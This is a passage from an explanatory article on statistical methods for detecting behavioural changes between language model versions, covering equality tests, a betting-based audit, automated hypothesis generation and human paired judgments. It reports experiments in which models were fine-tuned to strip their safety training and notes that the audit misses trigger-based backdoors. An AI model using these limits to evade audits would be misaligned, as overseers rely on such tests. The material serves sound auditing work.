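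The exact shares are doubtful. They imply that 62% of the 952 questions changed, but the paper gives a total of 45%. The index also uses the same noise estimate for every question, which makes a change of two answers in ten count as reliable. If both versions have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their scores will differ by two or more about half the time, but by five or more only about 4% of the time. The median shift among the questions that Cacioli classed as changed was five answers in ten, so many of the changes were too large to be explained by chance.

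A second pair, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, showed a similar pattern. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points. Qwen 3 did better on 47% of the analyzable questions and worse on 39%, and law was the subject in which performance declined. Randomly swapping the version labels could produce at least as many questions with worse results.

One answer per question does not reliably show these individual changes. Cacioli compared the two Llama versions using only each model's most probable answer and missed 42% of the questions that the index had classed as changed. A quarter of the flips found this way were on questions classed as unchanged. McNemar's test can still work with single answers, because random flips in the two directions tend to balance over many questions.

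### Comparing whole sets of answers

Some tests need no marking at all. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare sets of answers to find out whether two sources produce the same distribution of text. Their most effective test measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. If $k$ is that count, the statistic for a prompt is

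$$\text{average } k(\text{old},\text{old}) + \text{average } k(\text{new},\text{new}) - 2 \times \text{average } k(\text{old},\text{new}).$$

Suppose two answers from the same version match at 12 positions on average, and an old and a new answer match at 10. The statistic is then $12 + 12 - 20 = 4$. It would be close to zero if the versions didn't differ. The developer can get a p-value by shuffling the version labels many times and counting how often the statistic is at least 4.

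The researchers tested this on 25 prompts that asked models to continue a Wikipedia passage in up to 50 tokens. With 250 answers from each source, an average of ten per prompt, the median power was 77.4% against models that had been compressed or altered to watermark their text. No rater has to read the answers.

The test also detected fine-tuning. Gao, Liang and Guestrin trained Llama-3 8B on about 1,000 examples of code, then compared its continuations of Wikipedia text with the original model's. After one pass through the training data, the test's power was already above 50%, although the prompts were unrelated to code.

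Other changes were harder to detect. Commercial services often return plain text rather than tokens, and matching the texts character by character reduced the test's power. The test detected an 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1 8B only 7% of the time, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate. Matching by position is also crude, because one extra word at the start of an answer shifts every later token out of alignment.

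In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 commercial services that ran Meta's Llama models. Eleven of them produced text that differed from what the published weights produced. Each check cost less than a dollar. The test didn't reveal the cause, which could have been compression, a watermark or a software error.

A detected difference also doesn't show that the answers are worse. On a set of programming problems, a larger distance between two sources tended to come with a larger difference in accuracy, but distance explained only about 39% of the variation. In one case, two versions were far apart even though both failed nearly every problem, because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense. As with d′, a harmless new greeting could affect the distance more than a wrong dose of medicine.

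Learning that a model's answers have changed may not help a developer who has just fine-tuned it, because fine-tuning was meant to change them. The test is more useful when nothing should have changed, such as after moving a model to new hardware, or when a customer suspects that a provider has replaced a model without notice.

### Allowing for small changes

A developer can make a distribution test more relevant by comparing scores for a behavior instead of the text itself. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, do this with a betting test like the one described earlier. Both versions answer the same prompt, and a scorer gives each answer a number from 0 to 1, for instance for how toxic it is. A small neural network, $\phi$, learns from earlier prompts which scores are more typical of the old version and which of the new one.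 It then bets on the next pair of scores, $s_{\text{old}}$ and $s_{\text{new}}$, and the gambler's money is multiplied by

$$\frac{1 + \phi(s_{\text{old}}) - \phi(s_{\text{new}})}{e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

As before, turning \$1 into \$20 counts as evidence of a change.

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is how much change the developer will accept. When it is zero, any difference between the score distributions counts. When it is 0.0038, the gambler loses about 0.38% of their money on each prompt, so an advantage smaller than that won't make the money grow.

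Because the network can learn any pattern in the scores, the test can detect changes that leave the average the same. If some of the new version's answers became milder and others more toxic, the average might not change, but the network could learn to bet that extreme scores came from the new version. A win rate can miss this kind of change.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each during the process. For Llama 3, the test with zero tolerance detected nearly 80% of changes within 2,000 prompts, even for the versions closest to the original. Larger changes took fewer prompts to detect. When the researchers compared each original model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5%.

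They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks and found that toxicity rose each time. The largest shift came from a group that included describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences. Training on that group moved the model further from the original than training meant to make it refuse less. The test detected all five fine-tuned versions when the tolerance was 0.0038, the shift caused by changing only the random sampling settings, but rarely detected any of them when it was 0.076.

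The result therefore depends on a tolerance that is hard to interpret, because it measures distance in terms of what the network can learn, not in harmful answers per thousand. Basing the tolerance on a familiar change, as the researchers did with the sampling settings, makes it easier to interpret. The test also needs a scorer for the behavior. The researchers say the test isn't designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, which appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

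### Finding out what changed

Each of these scoring tests requires the developer to choose what to measure, and comparing whole sets of answers shows only that something changed. Pope and colleagues' method can suggest what changed by having one model describe the differences between two versions and another check the description.

The method groups prompts by subject and splits each group in two. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from the first part and writes a hypothesis, such as that the new version brings up politics more often. A second model reads answers from the other part, one at a time and without version labels, and scores from 0 to 100 how well each fits the description of one version. If the hypothesis describes only chance differences in the first 20 pairs, these scores shouldn't distinguish the versions.

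With 135 groups of prompts, some hypotheses would pass by luck, so the researchers use the Benjamini–Hochberg method to limit the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. They rank the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the $i$th with $i/135$ of 5%, so the first threshold is 0.04% and the 41st is 1.5%. They accept every hypothesis up to the last one whose p-value is below its threshold.

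In the persona experiment, accepted hypotheses separated the versions with an average AUC of 0.94 (a d′ of about 2.2). These differences were large, but how often the method identified them depended on whether the model behaved like the persona. It identified a Confucian persona from 87% of the groups of unrelated prompts, but a persona opposed to LGBTQ rights from only 10%.

A subtler test compared a Llama 2 model with a version that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. No hypothesis passed on the 135 groups of prompts about personality and values, but about ten passed on 50 groups of unfinished sentences from Wikipedia. The new version more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong, even on subjects unrelated to Harry Potter. The average AUC was 0.59, a d′ of about 0.3. A developer who had used only the first set of prompts would have missed this side effect.

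A hypothesis that passes the check may still be partly wrong. Pope and colleagues point out that hypotheses often combine several differences and that the check doesn't confirm every part. The number that pass also depends on which model does the checking. For a model with a few edited facts, an average of 29 hypotheses per set of prompts passed with one checker, but only 14 and 17 with two others.

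Kempf and colleagues tested a similar method with ordinary chatbot requests. A model lists the differences between the two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a program groups similar differences. The model then summarizes each group as a hypothesis. For each of 500 new prompts, a judge takes a 2-AFC test with an added "neither" option, seeing both answers in random order and choosing which one shows more of the described behavior.

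The researchers report how often the behavior appears separately from how often the judge's choice matches the prediction, because a win rate alone can't distinguish a rare change from a slight one. The distinction also affects how many pairs are needed. If a behavior appears in every pair and comes from the new version 55% of the time, detecting the change takes about 620 pairs. If it appears in only 10% of pairs but always comes from the new version, the win rate is again 55% when raters split evenly on the rest. However, a judge that can set those other pairs aside needs only about 70 pairs in total.

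The method also found changes that Google had not documented between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The newer version used more structured formatting, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

Kempf and colleagues compared this method with one based on a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. Both methods detected the increase in tables, but the second reported it as an increase in pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols used to draw them. A program that counts symbols could use that description, but a human rater would find "uses more tables" much easier to apply.

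### What raters can add

Paired judgment still works better for qualities that people can recognize but nobody has written a scorer for. Suppose users complain that a new version has become condescending. There is no answer key for condescension, and a word count probably wouldn't capture it. A rater can still say which of two answers is more condescending, without deciding how condescending an answer must be to count as a problem.

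An exploratory method can suggest which quality to ask raters about. If the new version seems more condescending, for example, the developer can draw new prompts, get new answers from both versions and ask raters which answer in each pair is more condescending. This takes far fewer comparisons than a triangle test would, because raters know which quality to judge.

The developer should write the question in plain words and test one quality at a time. A model might generate the description "more condescending, more verbose and less willing to admit uncertainty" for the new version. If raters agreed with it, the developer wouldn't know which part they were responding to. Length alone could explain their agreement, and a program can measure length without raters.
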